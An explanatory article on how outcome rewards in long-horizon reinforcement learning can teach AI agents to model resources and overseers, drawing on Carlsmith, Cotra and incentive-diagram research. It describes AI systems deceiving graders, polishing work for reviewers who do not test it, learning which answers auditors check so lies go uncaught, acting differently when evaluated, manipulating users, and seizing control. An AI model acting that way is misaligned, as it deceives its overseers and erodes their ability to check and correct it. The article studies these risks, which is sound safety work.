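# How outcome-based reinforcement learning on long-horizon tasks rewards modeling resources and overseers

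## The claim, and how pretraining and reinforcement learning work

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a result by taking actions such as running code, sending messages and spending money, and reading what comes back. Developers make such agents in two stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), they let the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust it so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely. One complete attempt, from first action to reward, is an episode. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps, and early choices affect a result scored much later. The score on such a task is often an outcome reward, which depends only on how the attempt ended.

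Several writers on AI safety have argued that outcome rewards on long-horizon tasks train an agent to keep track of whatever the result depends on. For example, an agent rewarded for a small business's profit after a simulated year will earn more if it buys differently when cash is short, drops a supplier who cheats, and raises prices only where customers will pay them. The reward doesn't mention suppliers, but actions that fit the facts about them tend to earn more than actions that ignore those facts, and RL makes the actions that earn more more likely. If the reward were the owner's approval instead of the profit, the agent would also benefit from tracking what impresses the owner and what the owner never checks.

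*Vending-Bench 2*, from Epoch AI, describes a similar test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs built the simulation. The agent is scored on its final money balance and faces hazards such as dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Because this is a test rather than a training run, it shows what such a reward would depend on, but not how training on it would affect a model.

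The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) started each agent with $500 and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find wholesalers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices, while a formula computed each day's sales from price, weekday, season, weather and the variety on offer. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, tracked stock and average daily sales and identified that weekends sold better, a pattern the designers had built in. In its shortest run, the same model treated orders as delivered before they arrived, failed to stock the machine, misread the rule for bankruptcy and announced that it was closing the business. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit.

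Good results do not prove that the agent itself did the modeling, though. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and graded them on final cash. The agents had to infer how satisfied customers were and what they would pay from cancellations, support records and social media posts. Only three of the language models finished above their starting balance, and a program of fixed rules, with no language model, beat them all. Whoever wrote the rules may have done the modeling in advance.

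A *resource* is anything limited that lets an agent do more, such as money, time, computing power or permissions. An *overseer* is any person or system that judges, approves, monitors or can correct the agent, and the *grader* is the overseer whose judgment sets the reward. In the vending machine test, the resources include cash, shelf space and time, since each tool the agent uses moves the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. The grader is a computer program that calculates a sum. The only people the agent can win over are suppliers and customers, who do not judge it.

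### Pretraining

Pretraining software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the quantity that training lowers is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. This loss is the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model was certain and right, the term is zero. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one eighth costs 3 bits.

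Each token in the training text therefore gives the model its own correction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that about 3 bits of information are available per token for most of pretraining. Learning anything that makes text easier to predict lowers the loss, and much of that text is about money, bosses, auditors and elections. A model can thus learn a lot about power and institutions without ever acting on that knowledge, and the later debate about what RL adds depends on this point.

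### Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward

In the second stage the model serves as a policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$: the probability of taking action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has seen and done so far. Training changes the weights so as to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The direction in which to change them is the policy gradient:

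$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\bigl(G_t - b\bigr)\right].$$

The first factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, is the change in the weights that would make the action taken more likely in that situation. The second, $G_t - b$, is a number. $G_t$ is the return, the total reward from step $t$ onward, and $b$ is a baseline, a reference point such as the average return of recent attempts. If the business made $900 and usually makes $700, the number is 200 and the update makes the actions of that episode more likely. If it made only $500, the number would be -200 and the update would make them less likely. The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the episodes that the current policy produces, estimated in practice from a sample of them.

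Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from the probability of an episode, which is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate from a limited sample less noisy without changing its average, because the probabilities of all actions add up to one and the terms the baseline adds average to zero.

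Because the environment's terms drop out of the RL gradient, no part of it compares the agent's picture of a supplier with the real supplier, whereas the pretraining loss compares a predicted token with the real one. The supplier affects training only through which episodes happen and how they end, so RL teaches the agent about suppliers only by reinforcing actions that earned reward.

The return at step $t$, written $G_t$, generally leaves out earlier rewards because they do not depend on the action taken at that step, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. An outcome reward arrives entirely after the last action, and language model training normally applies no discount for delay, so $G_t$ equals the final reward $R$ at every step. The first email to a wholesaler and the last price change therefore get the same multiplier.

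GRPO, a common method, gives every step of an attempt the same score. As *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the system runs a group of attempts at the same task, then scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its final reward $R$ and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at the vending business end with $200, $400, $600 and $800. The mean is $500 and the standard deviation is about $224, so every action in the best attempt scores about +1.34, including the bad ones, and every action in the worst scores about −1.34. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a reward of 0 or 1 and the same score for every token in an attempt.

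A single pass-or-fail score becomes a blunter signal as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to steps, reports that an agent's episode runs from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the episode fail, dozens of correct actions after it can receive the same penalty. The score also carries at most 1 bit of information, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calculates as less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for long reasoning problems and less than 1 bit per million tokens for the longest agent tasks.

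Learning still happens because the errors average out over many episodes. In about half of its attempts, an agent might check that a delivery has arrived before restocking. If checking raises profit, it will appear more often in the better attempts, and its scores will be positive on average. Backlund and Petersson saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a long summary of each day to its notes and never open it again. If such a habit has no effect on profit, it will appear about equally often in good and bad attempts, and its scores will tend to cancel. In a small sample they may not cancel, and training can then reinforce the habit by chance.

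The number of episodes this averaging takes depends heavily on the problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning from final scores alone is sometimes about as efficient as learning from a score at each step, and sometimes exponentially less efficient. In their example of the a less efficient case, which has only two steps, existing algorithms given a reward at each step need a number of episodes that grows with the square of the problem's dimension $d$. When only the total reward is given, any algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially in $d$. Training may therefore fail to find a piece of knowledge even when it would raise the score.

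To credit individual steps more precisely, Zhu and colleagues use the pooled attempts to estimate the chance of eventual success at each point. Each step receives credit equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the chance after it to the chance before it. This method raised success on a set of simulated household tasks by up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO. The credit still comes from the final result, so a step that doubles the estimated chance of success receives the logarithm of 2 before rescaling, whether it fixed a mistake or secured a larger budget.

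The gradient can only reweight actions that the policy already takes sometimes, which is why pretraining comes first. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel about his early work at OpenAI training agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, before there were strong language models to start from. He said that agents pressing keys at random almost never reach a reward, so they have almost nothing to learn from.

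### Representing, conditioning on and valuing

"The agent has learned about its overseer" can mean three different things, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

An agent *represents* a fact if someone can read the fact from the model's internal state. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. An agent *conditions on* a fact if changing only that fact changes its actions. For example, it might order less from a supplier who pads invoices than from an otherwise identical honest one. An agent *values* something if it pursues that thing for its own sake, not only because it helps with the task.

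A model can represent information without conditioning its behavior on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Amnesic probing tests for this by deleting the information a probe found and checking whether the model's behavior changes. The work that introduced this method found that how well a probe can read a property need not match how much the task depends on it, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts.

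In an example concerning oversight, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe could distinguish test questions from ordinary users' messages using the internal activations of six openly available models. They built the probe from 16 pairs of short prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, it scored above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of the distinction, and the probe's score for a question hardly predicted whether the answer would mention a test. Shifting the activations towards the "evaluator" side made most of the models they tried mention testing more often, so the information could affect the output. The study measured what models wrote about being tested, so it would have missed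 a model that behaved better under test without saying so. In the one model family with checkpoints from every stage of training, the probe already worked right after pretraining.

The policy gradient is computed from action probabilities and rewards, so it directly shapes how an agent conditions its actions on facts. A representation that changes no action does not affect reward. But an agent can hardly respond to a fact without representing it in some way, so the gradient also shapes representation indirectly. Its effect on valuing is harder to determine, because an agent that gathers cash to buy stock may act the same all year as one that gathers cash for its own sake, and the two then get the same reward and reinforcement. Their behavior would differ only where cash stopped being useful, for example if the owner asked for the money back. The claim about outcome rewards concerns representing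 and conditioning, so it can be true of an agent that values neither money nor influence.

### Strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) introduces the term *strategic awareness*, which connects this to debates about AI risk. Carlsmith says that a planning agent has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping various kinds of power over people and the world around it. By power he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, which includes most of what this subject calls resources. As a rough standard, such an agent could answer as well as a human can what would happen if it had access to more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

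Under Carlsmith's definition, a strategically aware system must both know about power and use that knowledge to make plans. The Go program AlphaGo does not qualify because it models only the board. A text predictor like GPT-3 would not qualify either, however much it had learned about power, unless it used that knowledge in making plans. In the terms above, strategic awareness requires both representing and conditioning, but not valuing. Carlsmith sets aside systems that value power for its own sake.

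Strategic awareness is one of three properties of the systems Carlsmith worries about, along with advanced capabilities and the ability to plan. If such a system had the wrong objectives, it would have reasons to gain and keep power over people, and would understand the world well enough to try. If the claim about outcome rewards is right, developers might not be able to prevent this by choosing not to build strategic awareness, because training for useful work would produce it as a by-product. Carlsmith thought this possible in 2021, and Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* extended the idea to knowledge of the training process and its human evaluators. Backlund and Petersson raise a related worry about their own vending machine, which is that many valuable uses of AI require acquiring capital, as do many hypothetical dangerous ones.

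## 2019 to 2021: which facts a reward makes worth knowing

At least in small cases, decision theorists can measure exactly whether a reward makes a fact worth knowing, using the value of information, which Howard defined in 1966. From 2019, researchers at DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Toronto used this and related ideas to develop a way to predict what an AI system trained on a given objective would come to use or influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyzed which variables an agent has an incentive to observe and which to change. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) refined those questions and proved a test for each that needs only a diagram of which variables affect which others.

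### Causal influence diagrams

The drawing is a causal influence diagram. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects, with no loops. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and a utility node for what the agent is trying to maximize. An arrow into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing. For example, if an agent writes a project plan, arrows run from the budget and the plan to the project's success, which is the utility. If the agent can see the budget, another arrow runs from the budget to the plan. Researchers still use the notation, including in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which applies it to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

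The *value of information* of a variable $X$ is the difference between two best cases:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \max_{\pi \text{ that can use } X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;-\; \max_{\pi \text{ that cannot}} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $U$ is the total utility. The test for value of information in a diagram adds an arrow from $X$ to the decision, if there isn't one, and treats the decision and everything else the agent sees as known. $X$ can have value of information exactly when an unblocked path connects it to a utility that the decision affects. The path may run against the arrows. If two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is blocked there unless that variable, or something downstream of it, is known. Any other variable in the middle of the path blocks it if that variable is known. The test applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because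 otherwise the added arrow would create a cycle.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, uses the example of Mr Jones deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, so the forecast carries information about the grass. Whether the newspaper arrived carries no such information, so Jones gains nothing by knowing it. He would also gain nothing from the forecast if he could see the weather itself.

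A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that forcing the variable to a different value would change the decision in some circumstances. To check a diagram for response incentives, we first delete the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the value-of-information test. A response incentive is possible exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows, still leads from the variable to the decision.

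Whether an optimal agent responds to a fact is a separate question from whether the fact has value of information, as an example from Everitt, Carey and their co-authors shows. A university's model predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Race has no value of information because it would not improve the predictions once the model has the school. But every optimal predictor responds to race, through the school. If the university hides the school from the model, race gains value of information, but the model can no longer respond to it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would help the pilot, but the altitude cannot affect what the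 pilot does. By the same logic, an agent can adapt to a reviewer's habits that it never observes, as long as those habits affect something it does observe, such as the length of the reviewer's comments.

An *instrumental control incentive* concerns influence. Suppose the agent had two copies of its decision, one that acted on the world only through $X$ and one that acted in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if changing only the copy that works through $X$ would change the expected utility. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

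$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o],$$

where $o$ is what the agent sees, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take under $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if only $X$ changed in that way. In the diagram, this is possible exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

A system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks has such a path through its users' opinions, since posts change opinions, which change clicks. The 2021 paper proposes instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing opinions but still earns reward for showing people what they like. The paper also classifies Stuart Russell's worry, that an advanced system would manipulate its human overseer, as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's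 behavior. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a shortsighted way of training agents, uses this test to show that an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode.

A diagram passes these tests if some set of numbers consistent with its arrows would produce the incentive, so passing doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The 2021 proofs also cover only a single decision, whereas a long task contains hundreds. One can treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, but Everitt and colleagues note in their later account that one then can't tell which decision an incentive belongs to. Their group has since proved a complete test for the value of information across many decisions, provided the agent remembers enough of what it has seen. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) addresses harder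 cases.

### A budget, with numbers

Suppose the project's budget is equally likely to be high or low. A thorough plan succeeds 90% of the time with a high budget and 20% of the time with a low one. A cheap plan succeeds 60% of the time with either budget. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

An agent that ignores the budget succeeds 55% of the time with thorough plans and 60% of the time with cheap ones, so it can do no better than 0.60. An agent that uses the budget writes a thorough plan when it is high and a cheap one when it is low, and averages

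$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.90) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60) = 0.75.$$

The value of information about the budget is 0.15. The budget also has a response incentive if the agent can see it or something it affects. It has no instrumental control incentive, because the plan doesn't change it. If the agent could also ask for more money, and always got it, it would succeed 90% of the time.

That describes the best possible policy, not what training does. For training, let $p_b$ be the probability that the agent writes a thorough plan when the budget is $b$, and let $z_b = \log\frac{p_b}{1-p_b}$ be the log-odds, which is zero when the plans are equally likely. If $q_b$ is the success rate of a thorough plan on budget $b$, the expected reward $J$ changes with the log-odds at the rate

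$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_b} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_b (1 - p_b)\,(q_b - 0.60).$$

The ½ is the chance of that budget. This is just the policy gradient, averaged over both plans and their results. If the plans start out equally likely, $p_b(1-p_b)$ is ¼, and the gradient is

- on a high budget, ½ × ¼ × 0.30 = +0.0375;
- on a low budget, ½ × ¼ × (−0.40) = −0.05.

Training therefore makes thorough plans more likely when there is money and less likely when there isn't. A policy that cannot tell the budgets apart has only one log-odds to adjust, so the two updates add up to −0.0125. It slowly learns to write cheap plans for everyone and ends up at 0.60.

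A neural network falls between these two cases because it uses the same weights in both situations. A simple version has log-odds $z = w_0 + w_1 x$, where $x$ is +1 for a high budget and −1 for a low one. The gradient for the general preference $w_0$ is again −0.0125. The gradient for $w_1$, which sets how much the budget affects the choice, is 0.0375 + 0.05 = 0.0875, seven times as large in magnitude. If $x$ stood for something unrelated to success, such as the color of the office walls, the average gradient for $w_1$ would be zero, but pretraining would teach the network the color wherever it helped predict text.

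The gradient can differ between budgets even when the value of information is zero. Suppose the thorough plan succeeded 70% of the time on a low budget. The diagram would be the same, but thorough plans would now be better on either budget, so the value of information would be zero. The gradients toward thorough plans would be +0.0375 on a high budget and +0.0125 on a low one. For a while, the agent would therefore write thorough plans more often when the budget was high, although this distinction would gain it nothing in the end.

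### The same sum for a reviewer

Now suppose the agent doesn't know who will review its work. Half the time the reviewer runs tests, and half the time the reviewer only reads the summary. The agent can put its effort into doing sound work or into making the work look polished. Sound work passes 70% of the time with either reviewer. Polished work passes 90% of the time with the summary reader and 30% of the time with the tester. The reward is 1 if the work passes.

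| | Budget | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Best average reward without the fact | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Best average reward with the fact | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Value of information | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Option whose log-odds training adjusts | thorough plan | polished work |
| Gradient where that option does better | +0.0375 (high budget) | +0.025 (summary reader) |
| Gradient where it does worse | −0.05 (low budget) | −0.05 (tester) |
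| Gradient if the policy cannot tell the cases apart | −0.0125 | −0.025 |
| Gradient for the weight on the fact | 0.0875 | 0.075 |

The algebra is the same for a budget and an overseer. It doesn't distinguish facts about the task from facts about who is judging, and it has no term for whether the polished work was any good. An agent that could pick its reviewer would always pick the summary reader and pass 90% of the time, the same rate as an agent that could always secure a high budget.

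An agent needs to track the reviewer only if reviewers differ. If nine in ten read only the summary, always polishing passes 84% of the time and adapting to the reviewer passes 88%, so the value of information falls to 0.04. If all of them read only the summary, it falls to zero. Training would then produce an agent that always polishes and has no need to represent reviewers. The weak oversight would still have shaped its behavior, but by producing a fixed habit rather than a model of the overseer. That habit would stop earning reward if a tester were hired.

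### When the reward fails to teach the fact

The agent has to be able to infer the fact from what it sees. Suppose it cannot see the budget but gets a hint, perhaps the tone of a manager's email, that is right 80% of the time. After a hint of a high budget, a thorough plan succeeds 76% of the time, and the agent's best average across both hints is 0.68. The hint raises that average by 0.08, about half as much as seeing the budget itself would. A hint that is right less than about 57% of the time does not help, since the cheap plan is then better whatever the hint. Outcome rewards also do not adjust for what the agent could not have known. Zhang points out that most credit assignment methods do not distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one made without a crucial piece of information, or from an attempt to gather that information.

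Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether RL makes a network keep information that is both inferable and useful. They trained small networks with memory to find treasure in a T-shaped maze. An observation at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor, so the network has to remember it. The researchers measured how much information the memory held about the belief, meaning the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to each possible state given everything seen so far. Both this information and the reward rose during training. In the maze with a corridor of length 50, no network with less than 5 bits of this information reached the maximum reward.

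They then added randomly drifting variables that had no bearing on the treasure, and the memory held less and less information about them as training went on. With four of these variables, it still held more about them than about the relevant ones, because there was more information about them to hold. The networks learned by Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action and generally requires it to keep more information than the best policy needs. They also had no pretraining, so the result applies only loosely to language models. Reward alone also does not always organize memory this way. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) defines ideal memory as the part of the belief on which the best action depends, and derives a structure that such memory should have. On a task of keeping a system stable, networks trained only on reward mostly lacked that structure,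 beyond what could be read from the state anyway. An extra training objective produced it in nearly all of them.

Even when the fact is plain to see, the agent has to try the better action before reward can reinforce it. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) lists exploration and assigning credit to steps as the two basic difficulties of learning from sparse rewards on long tasks. In the budget example, the factor $p_b(1-p_b)$ is 0.25 when the plans are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when the agent writes a thorough plan once in a hundred attempts, which makes the gradient about 25 times smaller. At that rate, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of including no thorough plan. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to discover a better choice at a fork, and the bound grows as the policy's choices there vary less. Zhang cites an experiment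 in which agents with sparse final rewards settled into repetitive, safe behavior. The starting probabilities come from pretraining, so a model trained on a lot of text about impressing busy managers may try a polished summary early on.

The last difficulty is noise, which generally gets worse as episodes lengthen. Suppose ten more steps follow the plan, each goes right nine times in ten, and a single mistake ruins the project. On a high budget, success falls from 90% to about 31% with the thorough plan and from 60% to about 21% with the cheap one. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 10, and telling the plans apart with the same confidence takes more than nine times as many episodes. *The Variance of Thought* finds this pattern in general, with the sampling needed to estimate a choice's effect rising exponentially with the number of steps that remain, even if the search branches.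 Learned estimates of how promising each intermediate state is can avoid much of this sampling, but only if they are accurate.

The update also gets noisier, because every extra step adds a term to it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the accumulating noise to a random walk and links it to training runs that suddenly collapse. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) calculates that, under its assumptions, this part of the variance grows roughly in proportion to episode length. Zhang warns against treating that as a law, since the variance also depends on the baseline, how the steps' terms are correlated and which episodes occur. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), rare actions can produce disproportionately large gradients. So the actions an agent has the least experience with may also give it the noisiest updates.

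The worked examples are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an agent will learn about its budget or its reviewer. A value of information of 0.10 is a sizeable gain in a two-step task with thousands of attempts, but it might never be distinguishable from noise when it is attached to one choice among several hundred.

### Incentives that a learner pursues or ignores

In a footnote to their later account, Everitt and colleagues list the choice of learning algorithm among the other forces that shape behavior. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already shown by experiment how much this choice can matter for learners that change the data they later receive. For example, a recommender can become more accurate at predicting clicks either by improving its predictions or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

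Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behavior would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick the behavior up more often than by chance given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Causal diagrams like those above show which incentives are present. To see which of these learners find, the researchers built two very simple tests, each with an intended way to do well and another whose incentive they wanted to stay hidden.

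In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. The program can therefore accept a worse score on one step to make the next one easier to predict.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

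Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth. The reward and the shortsighted training of each learner stayed the same. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, sacrificing present performance to improve their future situation.

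Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations for the cooperation and tested each in a separate experiment. The first is that the outer process judges learners over a longer time. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the total reward of the last $T$ steps, agents cooperated only if $T$ was greater than one. The second is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so its current cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards that it did not cause. Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers arranged the starting conditions. Without that, the agent always learned to defect.

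Ordinary policy gradient training on a long task reinforces an early sacrifice if it leads to a higher reward before the episode ends. The incentive to learn what makes the sacrifice worthwhile is therefore explicit. Krueger and colleagues add that incentives may also extend past the end of the episode. If developers repeatedly keep the agents that perform best across many projects, they could select for one that wins goodwill in one project and uses it in the next, even though no single episode rewards this. The agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiments were far simpler, with a policy that consisted of one number, so the results establish the mechanism but give little evidence of how strong it would be in a language model.

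They tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

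Context swapping did not work in a more realistic setting, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also shifted users' interests further and changed the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate; below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the simulation diverge as their users change, so a recommendation that suits the users in one copy may not suit those in the next.

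## 2021 to 2022: the prediction that long real-world tasks would teach strategy

The learners in those experiments were tiny. From April 2021, several researchers tried to predict what would happen if developers trained far more capable models on real work. They had no such models to experiment on, so they argued from what the work would require and what the training would reward. Three of their arguments appear below as numbered premises. Each premise about the model has a label showing whether it concerns the model's knowledge, behavior or goals.

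### Carlsmith: strategic awareness is useful

Carlsmith started in 2021 from what people would want AI to do:

1. People want AI systems to sell products, run experiments and pursue political or military aims.
2. Such work requires, or at least benefits from, planning with a model of the world that covers other people and the available levers of power. (knowledge)
3. Where a task does not need such a model, the cheapest way to automate the task may still produce one, or one may arise unplanned. (knowledge)
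4. Developers therefore have strong incentives to build strategically aware systems.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" to include incentives to make things nobody wanted. In his example, if people will pay for tables and the cheapest material is flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay more for fire-resistant ones.

This argument is about developers' choices and doesn't depend on outcome rewards. Carlsmith remarks that pretraining on large collections of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. He also suggests that strategic knowledge and planning could develop without developers intending it. A system might infer a strategically important fact from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it, and training on a task that seems to need no planning, such as predicting text, might still produce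 planning inside the model.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if other kinds of system turned out to do the work as well. He is also wary of his own reasoning, because people have often assumed that an AI system would need whatever ability humans use for a task, and he thinks their record is poor. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that one might have expected driving to require.

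A company could also divide the work among several AI systems. In Carlsmith's example, one system proposes business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits them into tasks. No single system is trying to maximize earnings, but together they plan strategically. People could check each system separately, but the combination would still contain the strategic knowledge.

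### Cotra: a model that learns how its graders judge

In *Without specific countermeasures* (July 2022), Cotra argued that the pressure comes from training itself. In the paper's scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. The scenario assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, uses a training method that scales that far, and takes only basic and obvious safety measures. Cotra did not think events would unfold exactly this way, but expected the conclusions to apply to more realistic cases.

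1. Training on many hard tasks gives Alex a broad understanding of the world and makes it a creative planner. (knowledge, assumed at the start)
2. Alex comes to understand its own training, including the psychology of the people who score it. (knowledge)
3. Those people make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty.
4. Training therefore pushes Alex to deceive them when that pays. (behavior)
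5. Once many copies of Alex are at work in the world and humans can no longer follow what they do, taking control serves almost any goal Alex might have. (motives)

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it with RL on a wide range of tasks. Cotra calls this stage *human feedback on diverse tasks*, although automatic measures supply some of the rewards. For software, the reward might combine how fast the code runs with what reviewers think of its style. For business advice, it might combine how promising the advice sounds with how things go when people follow it, so it depends on both the reader and the market. After deployment, the training signal could include how much money Alex makes for Magma per day.

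Alex would have plenty of evidence about its graders, because it could learn from each score something about what they look for and what they miss. Its developers would also deliberately teach it that it is a machine learning model, because knowing this makes it a better assistant. To automate AI research, it would have to know how people design rewards and build the web pages on which graders enter scores. Cotra argues that hiding all this would remove much of the model's economic value. By the end, Alex would understand its graders' biases, much as a student might know how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays.

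Cotra contrasts this with GPT-3, which could say that OpenAI had trained it but could not consistently use such facts to predict text about its own design. The contrast doesn't show how much of the improvement would come from RL, because Alex also learns a great deal by reading, and better text prediction alone might close some of the gap.

Cotra uses *playing the training game* to mean making one's behavior look as desirable as possible to the trainers while knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever that earns more reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have earned more reward by hiding this than by saying so. In a modern case, Alex might make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day while leaving it exposed to rare, costly failures that evaluators don't think about.

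If graders reward the true answer on 98% of questions and a popular falsehood on the other 2%, an honest model earns an average of 0.98 per question, while a model that knows both the truth and where the graders are wrong can earn 1. Honesty earns as much only if the graders make no mistakes that the model can recognize. The extra 0.02 is a value of information, like the one for the two reviewers earlier, and it exists only because the graders are right on some questions and wrong on others. If they always rewarded flattery, a model could earn just as much by always flattering them.

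Magma could audit some answers and punish lies, but Cotra argues that ordinary safety measures would change how a model games its training without stopping it. Suppose the reward is 1 for an uncaught lie, −10 for a caught lie and 0 for honesty on the same question. Lying then beats honesty on average only if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If auditors catch 20% of lies overall, a model that cannot tell which questions they check does best by being honest. But if they would catch 2% of lies on half the questions and 38% on the other half, a model that can tell the halves apart gains an average of 0.78 for each lie in the first half. The audits make lying rarer but also reward the model for knowing what the auditors check.

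In the *Appendices* to the piece, Cotra applies similar reasoning to more varied training. Varied tasks and graders would make Alex less sure who was judging it, which would sometimes make it more honest. But they would also reward Alex less for following fixed habits and more for working out how each new episode will be scored. On a narrow set of tasks, designers might be able to ensure that a simple habit of honesty always earns the most reward, although Cotra thinks this would be difficult.

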